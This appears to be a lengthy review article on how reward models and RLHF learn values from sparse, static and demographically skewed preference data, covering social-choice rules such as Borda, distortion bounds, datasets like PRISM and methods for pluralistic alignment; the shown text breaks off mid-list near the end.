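# AI Alignment from Sparse, Static and Demographically Skewed Data: Methods That Adapt and Generalise

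## How AI models learn values from people, and three ways the data fall short

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, preferences and goals. For language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, much of this work relies on people's judgments. A developer shows people some of a model's answers, records which ones they prefer, and trains the model to write more like those. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers still use it, alongside newer training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

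The procedure is appealing because nobody can write down a complete rule for a good answer, while most people can say which of two answers they like better. But the result depends on who answered, how often and when. Few people supply these judgments, while the finished systems have at least hundreds of millions of users. Even a flawless algorithm will learn the wrong values if the data misrepresent people's preferences, yet Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* that researchers have concentrated on training algorithms and tacitly assumed that the data reflect what people really prefer.

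### From a comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first take a language model that has only learned to continue text and train it on questions paired with good answers until it replies to questions.

Developers then collect preferences. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person reads them and picks one. The record of that choice is called a *preference comparison*. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred before training. The chosen answer need not be correct or even good, only better in that person's judgment than the alternatives shown. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model modified to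 output a single score for any prompt and answer.

In the last step, the language model writes many answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces human judgment at this stage, even on prompts for which nobody ever judged any answers.

Two variations matter today. Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Many developers also let a language model do some of the judging, because it costs far less than using people. Lambert reports that academic studies find AI-made comparisons about as useful as human ones, but that leading companies guard their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Lambert also reports that outsiders do not know what mix of the two was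 used to train the latest models. AI judges carry the biases of their underlying models, so using them does not settle whose values count.

To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the *Bradley-Terry model*. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

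Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) is about 0.82, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 82 per cent. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training uses this probability to calculate a penalty. If the person picked A, the penalty is the negative logarithm of 0.82, or about 0.20; if the person picked B, it is the negative logarithm of 0.18, or about 1.70. The training program adjusts the reward model to make the average penalty over all comparisons as small as it can.

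The formula includes the prompt and the answer but not the person who judged the answer. When developers fit it to everyone's comparisons at once, they get a *pooled reward model*, in which ten judgments from one person carry the same weight as one judgment each from ten people. Any peculiarity in how the data were collected therefore affects the model's scores.

### Sparse, static and skewed

A dataset is *sparse* when it holds few judgments from each person and few on each topic. It is *static* when its judgments were collected once and never updated. It is *skewed* when the people who gave the judgments differ from the people the trained system will affect. These defects often occur together, and writers often confuse them, but each can occur without the others.

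In a hypothetical city of 100,000 adults, the council wants an assistant trained on residents' judgments about fifty topics, from parking to school meals. Three teams each build a dataset.

| Dataset | Who judges | Comparisons from each person | Collection | Only defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 adults drawn by lot | 2 | Every year | Sparse |
| B | 500 adults drawn by lot | 250, five on each topic | Once, three years ago | Static |
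| C | 500 adults under 35, drawn by lot | 250, five on each topic | Every year | Skewed |

Dataset A yields 1,000 comparisons a year, or 20 per topic. With only 20 comparisons, an estimate of the share of residents who prefer one kind of answer has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Each resident has judged at most two of the fifty topics, so the assistant has to predict their views on the rest. More comparisons of the same kind would solve both problems.

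More comparisons would not correct the error in dataset C. Suppose under-35s make up 30 per cent of the city's adults, and 70 per cent of them want blunt answers about parking, compared with 40 per cent of other adults. The true share for the city is then 49 per cent (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40). The estimate from dataset C is 70 per cent, and doubling the number of comparisons would only make that wrong estimate more precise.

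Dataset B was accurate when the team collected it. If support for blunt answers has since dropped from 60 to 45 per cent, the team can't tell from the data and would have to ask people again.

In practice, demographic skew can make data sparse. A community that makes up ten per cent of users but only two per cent of a sample is under-represented, and for the same reason there is little data on it. Buying data repeatedly does not necessarily make them less static. Developers buy comparisons in batches because judgments work best on answers from the model currently in training, and Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. New batches update the answers, but they record a change in values only if comparable people judge comparable prompts each time.

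Yeh and colleagues re-examined part of a widely used set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic and found some outright mislabelling, along with cases where both answers were harmful and the annotator could not reject both. But where their annotators disagreed with one another, they traced 28 per cent of the cases to the subjectivity of the question, 29 per cent to different criteria and 37 per cent to different thresholds for the same criterion. Most of that disagreement came from people with different standards, and removing it as noise would discard information that pluralistic methods need.

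### From forty contractors to PRISM

The early alignment datasets came from very small groups. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers hired and trained their own labelers. In an optional survey, the labelers reported a range of ethnicities, nationalities and ages but leaned White and American. The paper argues that a model's labelers should include members of the groups it affects. For *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system, 56 contractors supplied the data, and the five busiest supplied about half. Each comparison took around ten minutes on average, which partly explains why judgments are scarce.

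The best-known case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the three-step pattern. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) summarises OpenAI's disclosures about its 40 contractors. Of these, 53 per cent were in Southeast Asia and 17 per cent in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and 90 per cent had an undergraduate or master's degree. OpenAI also screened applicants partly for agreement with its own researchers' rankings, so people with different preferences were less likely to get the job. The percentages may cover only some of the contractors, since *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that 19 labelers answered the satisfaction survey sent with the demographic one.

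Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers from this period and found that much of the work assumed human preferences to be stable, universal and objective. Those assumptions made the defects easy to overlook, because stable preferences need to be collected only once and, if they are also universal, it hardly matters who provides them.

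Annotator pools have grown since, but outsiders know less about them. Chalkidis found no information on annotators for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later models, and Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) note in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. They add that the major public preference datasets keep either one annotator's label or a single consensus label for each example, and a consensus label doesn't show who disagreed.

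To learn different people's values, researchers need a dataset that records who made each judgment, and many use PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. They recruited 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, matching both samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to keep countries with the most active Prolific workers from dominating the sample.

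Participants first filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave, including a short "constitution" in their own words. The researchers then asked each participant to have six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two on something the participant valued, and two on a controversial issue in the participant's community or country. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn. Four ratings on one opening message yield up to six preference comparisons, so the ratings can be used in the standard recipe.

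PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each labelled with a code for the participant and linked to that person's profile. Its participants are far less skewed than those in earlier datasets, but they still lean White, Western and educated, and about 40% of them came from two countries. The data are also sparse. The average participant held between five and six conversations, while the researchers sorted the opening messages into 22 topics and left almost a third of them unassigned. All the data were collected between 22 November and 22 December 2023, using answers of 50 words or fewer from models of that year.

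### Five things "it generalises" can mean

A method that learns values from such data has to work on cases outside them. Researchers report success at this under the one word "generalisation", which covers at least five different achievements:

1. *New prompts.* The same people ask about something they have not judged before.
2. *New answers.* The prompts are familiar, but the answers come from another model or express views that no earlier answer contained.
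3. *New people from the same population.* An *unseen user* was not in the training data, supplies a few comparisons afterwards, and resembles the people who were.
4. *Absent populations.* The data contain no judgments at all from the group in question.
5. *Later times.* The people may be the same, but their values may have moved.

To test for any of these, researchers must keep the corresponding part of the data out of training: some prompts, some answers, some people, a whole group, or a later period. Most experiments hold out only one or two. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of 70 works, say that holding out questions tests a different capability from holding out groups or later periods. They also point out that, even within one survey, measuring accuracy by age and by gender does not establish how accurate a model is for older women,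 for example.

People can only choose among the answers they are shown, so a view that no model expressed won't appear in the comparisons, however many people take part. The Community Alignment dataset illustrates this.

An experiment on PRISM shows that a good average result can hide a worse one for some people. Kirk and colleagues let small random groups choose the AI model they rated highest on average, then measured how well that model suited other people. When 100 white Americans chose, the American sample as a whole was served at least as well as when a representative group of 100 chose, but participants who were not white were served worse.

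*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, in September 2025. The researchers had trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the 2023 judgments, and in blind comparisons the participants preferred the trained versions to the untrained original. The margin was about as large in conversations on emotional wellbeing, a subject missing from the 2023 study, as on the old subjects. This is real evidence that the training carries over to new prompts and later times, and it comes from the participants themselves, whereas much of the research has relied on simulated users.

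This result needs two qualifications. First, the trained versions wrote longer answers, and on the opening message each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once the researchers allowed for length, the advantage shrank considerably, most of all for the version trained on everybody's judgments together. Part of what carried over was therefore a preference for longer answers rather than a value. Second, the test involved only people already in the training data. The personalised version has a learned entry for each of them and uses a generic entry for anyone else, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform for new users and no evidence of how it would perform for populations missing from the data.

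Kirk and colleagues showed the returning participants the constitutions they had written in 2023, and 92 per cent agreed that the text still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence that the preferences were stable, but people tend to stand by their own words when shown them, and 47 per cent made edits, mostly small, when offered the chance. The constitutions also concern how an AI model should behave, so people's opinions on abortion or immigration could change while they still wanted polite and factual answers.

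### What to do with disagreement

Even if the data were plentiful, current and representative, people would still disagree, and somebody would have to decide how the model should handle that. *Pluralistic alignment* tries to align AI systems to people whose values differ without treating the differences as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three aims that the field now commonly uses. A hypothetical question from Wu and Bodhwani, whether a city should expand its car-free streets, shows how these aims differ. Half the residents want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep the present access for cars.

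A model that *covers the range of reasonable views* describes all three positions in its reply. This is called Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the ideas the public finds acceptable. A tester can check coverage, the share of supported views that appear in the reply, and validity, the share of views in the reply that people support. A reply with four views, two of which are among the three above, scores two thirds on coverage and one half on validity. The weak point of this approach is the word "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it, and they concede that a badly drawn window produces false balance.

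A model that *matches a population's distribution of views* gives each answer as often as the population does. Asked many times, it would favour broad expansion in half its replies. This suits simulated surveys better than advice, since the model will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Somebody must also specify the population, and a model can match it overall while misrepresenting groups within it. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A 80 and 20 per cent of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall 50 per cent right, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

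A model that *steers to a chosen view* answers from a perspective that somebody specifies, for instance that access for people with limited mobility comes first. Its answers must be faithful to that perspective, not merely different, because a model told to answer as an elderly Indonesian may simply produce a stereotype. Researchers disagree on whether personalisation, the fitting of a model to one user, counts as steering. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes it, whereas Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring field because predicting one user's preferences does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their objection is a sound warning about what a result proves, but the methods overlap so heavily that strictly separating the two fields would exclude much of the relevant evidence.

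The most harmful defect in the data depends on which of these aims a developer has. To cover the range of views, the developer needs a sample that includes someone from every position, but the proportions can be wrong. To match a distribution, the developer needs the right proportions, so skew does direct damage. To steer a model to one person's views, the developer needs enough judgments from that person, and a handful of comparisons per person is too few to train a separate reward model for each user. Low-rank reward models, which combine a few shared scoring functions with different weights for each person, are one attempt to learn from so few comparisons.

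## What one shared reward model learns when people disagree

A pooled reward model gives each answer a single score, even when the people who judged it disagree. Fitting the model therefore settles their disagreement by a definite rule. Social choice theorists, who use mathematics to study how individual preferences combine into a collective decision, have studied this rule as a way of counting votes since the eighteenth century.

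*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies RLHF with what it calls hidden context, meaning anything that influences a judgment but never reaches the reward model, such as who the judge was. It proves that a pooled reward model then ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to a rival, averaged over all the rivals. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the algebra, which is much older than language models, to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose result Bradley and Terry later rediscovered.

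### How the majority's favourite can lose

Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the same prompt. Each person's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Ordering the answers by total points gives the same result as ordering them by their average share of wins against the other two.

| Ranking | People | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 55 | 110 | 55 | 0 |
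| B, C, A | 45 | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 145 | 45 |

A would beat either rival in a straight vote, by 55 to 45. But B wins the Borda count, because nobody ranks it last.

The Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order because its average penalty is smallest when each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, equals its win rate in the data. Here A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, B 72.5 per cent and C 22.5 per cent. If C's score is set at zero, only scores of about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B reproduce those rates. The fitted model then predicts that 63 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do.

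Without C, A has 55 points and B has 45, so A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. Which of two answers wins can therefore depend on which other answers people see.

B may be the right winner, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority, and they report the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers. A developer might reasonably want a compromise answer on parking but not on a question of fact. The problem is that developers usually apply Borda without having chosen it.

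Small changes in data preparation can change which rule the reward model follows. Many developers collect several judgments on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model fitted to such labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule). In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the same 100 people now get A.

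People can also manipulate a Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If A's 55 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would become 110 for A, 90 for B and 100 for C, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport. A paid contractor has little reason to do so, but an organised group of users might.

The proof assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the model can give any answer any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a unique solution. Real reward models depart from these conditions. Most importantly, one network scores every answer, so changing one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less, but that a reward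 model which only adds up weighted features cannot implement Borda. Halpern and colleagues explain that training such a model can reverse even a unanimous preference, because the same few weights must also fit all the other comparisons. The Borda result is therefore a good guide to how pooling tends to shift rankings, but not to the exact ranking a particular reward model will produce.

### How much users can lose

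Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of value from reading a paragraph about a college grant they don't need, and 20 per cent gain 20 points because it tells them how to pay for college. Including the paragraph adds 3.2 points per user on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1), yet four comparisons in five favour leaving it out. A more representative sample would not solve this, because the same would happen even if the 80 and 20 per cent matched the population exactly.

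Pooling people's comparisons ranks answers by their average value when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every answer, as they would if disagreement were random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons when some answers divide people more than others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large the loss can get. They define a training method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the average value users would get from the best possible model to the average value they get from the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while at 2.5 users may get only 40 per cent of the attainable value.

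In the analysis, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to a Bradley-Terry formula based on their own values. The parameter β sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. At β = 5, a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 99.3 per cent of the time, but when two answers differ by only 0.1, they pick the one they value more only about 62 per cent of the time.

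This is enough to hide the answer with the highest average value. Suppose 20 per cent of users value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80 per cent value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority almost always choose X, while the majority hardly care and choose against it only 62 per cent of the time. Together, their choices make every comparison come out at about 50–50. X is worth 0.20 to the average user, 2.5 times the 0.08 that each other answer is worth, but a developer with one comparison from each user cannot tell which answer is X.

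Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 at β = 5. They compared the standard method with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted model, without using a single score.

| Method | Worst-case distortion if training may change the model freely | Worst-case distortion if the model must stay close to its starting point |
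|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with a pooled reward model | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Exponential in β or worse |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Lower limit for any method, one comparison per user | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The right-hand column matters because developers normally penalise a language model for drifting far from the version they started with. The exponential case needs an unlucky combination in which almost all the comparisons involve a popular answer that the starting model almost never gives, and the reward model fits those comparisons well but puts the two remaining answers in the wrong order. Because of the penalty, the language model can only shift between those two, so it learns to give the one that a tiny minority likes.

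*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), a later paper co-authored by Haghtalab, partly defends RLHF. It analyses a version that caps extreme reward scores and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model tends to give. In a representative case, distortion grows in proportion to β times a measure of that mismatch. When the two sets of answers match, distortion is of order β, within a constant factor of the best any method can do. Developers come close to such a match when they buy fresh comparisons of their current model's answers, but may be far from it when they reuse an old public dataset.

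So pooling is a reasonable way to serve the average user, given how little a comparison reveals. But even the best method loses value when comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and a good average doesn't show which users benefit. In the three-answer example, Nash learning would choose A every time and leave the 45 people in the minority with their last choice.

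An easier improvement is to record which judgments came from the same person. If one population is indifferent between two kinds of answer and another is split into two equal camps with strong opposing views, one comparison from each person gives a 50–50 result in both. Two comparisons from each person can distinguish the populations, because members of a camp choose consistently and indifferent people do not. Halpern and colleagues report that in simplified models, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences. Developers lose this information if they delete annotator codes before training.

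### When a sample speaks for a population

This theory leaves out the more basic problem that developers hear from a small sample of people on a small sample of issues, but need the result to hold for everybody else. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats this as a statistical learning problem.

In Qiu's framework, each data point is one person's view on one issue, with both drawn at random. The developer has a set of permitted policies, each of which gives a decision on every issue, and picks the policy that agrees with the most judgments in the sample. For yes-or-no issues, the share of sampled judgments that a policy matches will be within ε of the share it matches in the whole population, for every permitted policy at once and with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the number of judgments n satisfies

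n ≥ (c / ε²) × V × (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

where c is a constant. V, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the set of policies is: it is the largest number of issues on which the permitted policies can produce every possible combination of decisions. If the hypothetical city council from the previous section could decide its fifty topics in any combination, V would be 50. If it had to choose between two fixed party programmes, V would be 1, and it would need less than a fiftieth of the data. Halving the permitted error takes at least four times as many judgments.

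The formula depends on the total number of judgments, however many each person gives. Two comparisons from each of many residents can therefore support a sound collective decision, even though they reveal very little about any one resident. Sparse data harm personalisation more than they harm a citywide vote. The formula is useful for showing what drives the error, but the exact bound is of little use for a large neural network, which is so flexible that the formula would require far more judgments than anyone collects.

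The guarantee covers only the population and the mix of issues the sample came from. For any other population, the possible error combines the sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, with the difference between the two populations, which does not. In the city example, more comparisons from under-35s could not correct the estimate because they contain no information about how older residents differ. The same limit applies to prompts, so a policy that matches people's views on a mix of everyday questions may match them badly on medical ones.

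Even within the right population, the guarantee covers only the share of judgments a policy matches, so the same minority can lose on every issue. Qiu also proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for issues with three or more options. If a decision procedure may rank the options on each issue in any order, it cannot reliably do all three of the following: follow unanimous preferences, reach a firm verdict whenever the population leans one way, and keep its ranking of two options unaffected by views about other options. Borda fails the third condition, as removing C showed.

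### An experiment with real ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests the effects of combining ratings in different ways. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. All the prompts concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety training so that participants would see some objectionable ones. Each of the 1,761 prompt-answer pairs had about three raters on average, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases.

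Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Age, politics and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings, but they did affect other ratings. Black participants rated the answers 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a statistical model of ratings on a five-step scale, so they don't mean that women flagged 18 per cent more answers as toxic. Members of the same group also disagreed substantially. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 on toxicity, so gender or politics doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

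The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on these ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement between raters had a larger effect than the raters' gender.

| What the researchers did with the ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
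|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each answer | 0.229 |
| Used the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Used only the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Used only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings worked about as well as keeping them all, even though it erases the record of who disagreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that inclusive methods make models safer, but the figures support only the narrower conclusion that discarding ratings makes results worse, whether by outvoting them, ignoring all but one or dropping contested answers.

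Training on finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more, by 0.242 with five steps, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with a simple agree or disagree. This fits the theory, since a finer scale records some of the intensity that a yes-or-no choice loses. But the agree-or-disagree version also left out all neutral ratings, so part of the difference may come from having less data.

The training method also made a large difference. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation cut toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, cut it by 0.020. This makes it risky to compare datasets across studies that used different algorithms, because the choice of algorithm can affect the results much more than who supplied the ratings.

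However, lower toxicity is a poor measure of how well a model represents a group. The participants disagreed about what counts as toxic, but the experiment scored every model by GPT-4o-mini's standard alone. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, which does not show how well it agrees with the participant groups. If men and women judge toxicity differently and GPT-4o-mini is stricter than men, a model that follows men's ratings faithfully should score as more toxic because it represents men well. A model that refused to discuss gender would score very well without representing any group.

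Judging models by a single standard can be misleading. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings, and the paper calls this an improvement. But Black participants had rated the original answers more generously, which may have given the training program less contrast between good and bad answers. If so, the lower score doesn't mean that these participants wanted less emotional awareness. To measure representation, researchers would have to ask new members of each group which trained model's answers they prefer.

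### Whose opinions reward models favour

Another approach is to examine finished reward models directly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) tested seven open reward models on questions from OpinionQA, a set of 493 survey questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. The models scored every possible reply to each question. Yang converted each model's scores into percentages, as if the model were a population, and measured how closely they matched the replies of 60 demographic groups.

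How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. In a parallel test on PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models. In OpinionQA, the average correlation between these rankings was 0.67 overall, 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and only 0.30 for ethnic groups. Southerners with little formal education were matched best, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes were matched less well.

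This result is surprising because many early annotators were young graduates, and it calls for caution. A reward model learns to rank answers, not to estimate how many people hold a view. If its scores are close together, converting them to percentages gives each reply a nearly equal share, so any group with evenly spread opinions will look like a good match. This could produce some of the agreement between models without any shared bias towards particular groups. Yang also gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the rankings may not hold for current reward models.

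In Yang's test, prompting the reward models to answer for a particular group, in three different wordings, barely changed how closely they matched that group. So a developer can't count on fixing a pooled reward model afterwards by describing the user in the prompt.

### The case for pooling

People agree about much of what they want from an assistant, such as correct arithmetic and working code, and a shared reward model loses little there. The 85 per cent disagreement that Ali and colleagues found is consistent with this, because they used contentious prompts and an unfiltered model. But a developer can't tell from a pooled score whether people agreed. An answer that everyone finds tolerable can receive the same score as one that half of them love and half detest.

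Pooling also reduces noise. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, averaged ratings cut toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.146 for a single person's rating of each answer, which suggests that even three opinions are much better than one. With only a handful of judgments from each person, a separate model for each would mostly reproduce their mistakes and moods. But some differences between groups are systematic rather than random, as in the Pell Grant case, and averaging doesn't change that.

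Counting votes also limits the influence of fanatics, since a person who cares a hundred times more than others still casts one vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Ignoring how much each person cares hurts low-income students in their example, but in another setting it would protect everyone from a small group with violent demands.

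The evidence is against the claim that a shared reward model provides a safety floor, a minimum standard that no user's preferences can override. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer higher in 4 per cent of cases. One trained on both kinds of judgment did so in 25 per cent, because an answer's helpfulness could offset its harm.

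The harmlessness model did no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. The researchers therefore trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the rate of harmful choices to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The model was trained without labels for which standard each annotator had used, so developers could apply the method to existing pooled data. But it still made harmful choices 13 per cent of the time, so a standard that must hold for every user needs a separate rule outside the average. Developers can then handle the remaining disagreements differently, for example by having a jury of reward models vote or by learning what each person wants.

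## Why the choice of answers shown to people limits what can be learned

To learn what different people want, developers need comparisons in which people with different values choose different answers. A representative sample of people does not guarantee such comparisons.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about healing taking time. Suppose a developer shows four answers to 1,000 people chosen at random, 400 of whom would want the religious reply. If all four answers are secular, those 400 still have to choose one, and they may pick the warmest or the shortest. The developer then has 1,000 honest choices from a representative sample, but no information about who would prefer a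 religious reply. Giving religious people's choices more weight would not help, because those choices also reflect preferences about warmth and length. The reward model will still produce a score for a religious reply, but the comparisons provide no evidence for that score.

### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested whether ordinary model answers leave out values that many people hold. They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, national pride, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, openness to social change). The second runs from survival values (priority on economic and physical security, low trust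 in outsiders) to self-expression values (priority on autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions).

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or help with public speaking, and showed each participant 20. Every prompt had four answers: one from each end of a value dimension, a balanced one, and the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned the two dimensions above.

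The researchers scored each choice of a secular-rational answer as 1, a balanced answer as 0.5 and a traditional answer as 0, then averaged each person's scores. They scored the other dimension the same way, with self-expression as 1. In every country, people's averages centred near the middle and varied widely. The results looked similar across the five countries, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country.

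Next, 21 language models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models leaned both secular-rational and self-expressive. They leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

The paper's best-known figure is that the models' English answers match only 41 per cent of human preference scores. To compute it, the researchers took the lowest score any model received on each of two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If those lowest scores were 0.55 and 0.60, a person who scored 0.7 and 0.8 would count as matched, but a person who scored 0.9 and 0.4 would not. The other 59 per cent of people scored below every model on at least one dimension. The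 figure does not mean that people liked only 41 per cent of the answers.

The main analysis probably overstates the gap because it leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose that answer 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random choice. The researchers excluded these cases because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expressive, so participants often had two answers of that kind to choose from. When these cases are included, people's scores shift towards self-expression, although many people in each country stay on the survival side and the traditional–secular scores stay balanced.

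The individual scores are also noisy. An American who saw 20 prompts judged about 14 on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they split evenly, and fewer than three per dimension remain once the default choices are removed. Averages of three choices vary widely even among people with identical tastes. The finding that models lean one way and not everyone shares that preference is convincing, but the exact figure of 41 per cent is not.

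### Asking one model for answers that differ

Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness in its choice of words, controlled by a setting called temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not reliably produce answers with a wider range of values. With ordinary sampling, on average across models, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers contained a traditional answer and 30 per cent contained a survival-oriented one.

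Sampling more answers is a poor way to give people a traditional option. If each answer independently had a 4 per cent chance of being traditional, a set of four would include at least one traditional answer about 15 per cent of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Raising that to 60 per cent would take about 23 answers, far more than people will read before choosing.

The models are able to write traditional replies but rarely do so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely in the same set. Their version needs only a prompt:

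1. The developer sends the user's message to one model, with an instruction to write four responses that "represent diverse values" and to mark where each begins.
2. The model writes a first answer.
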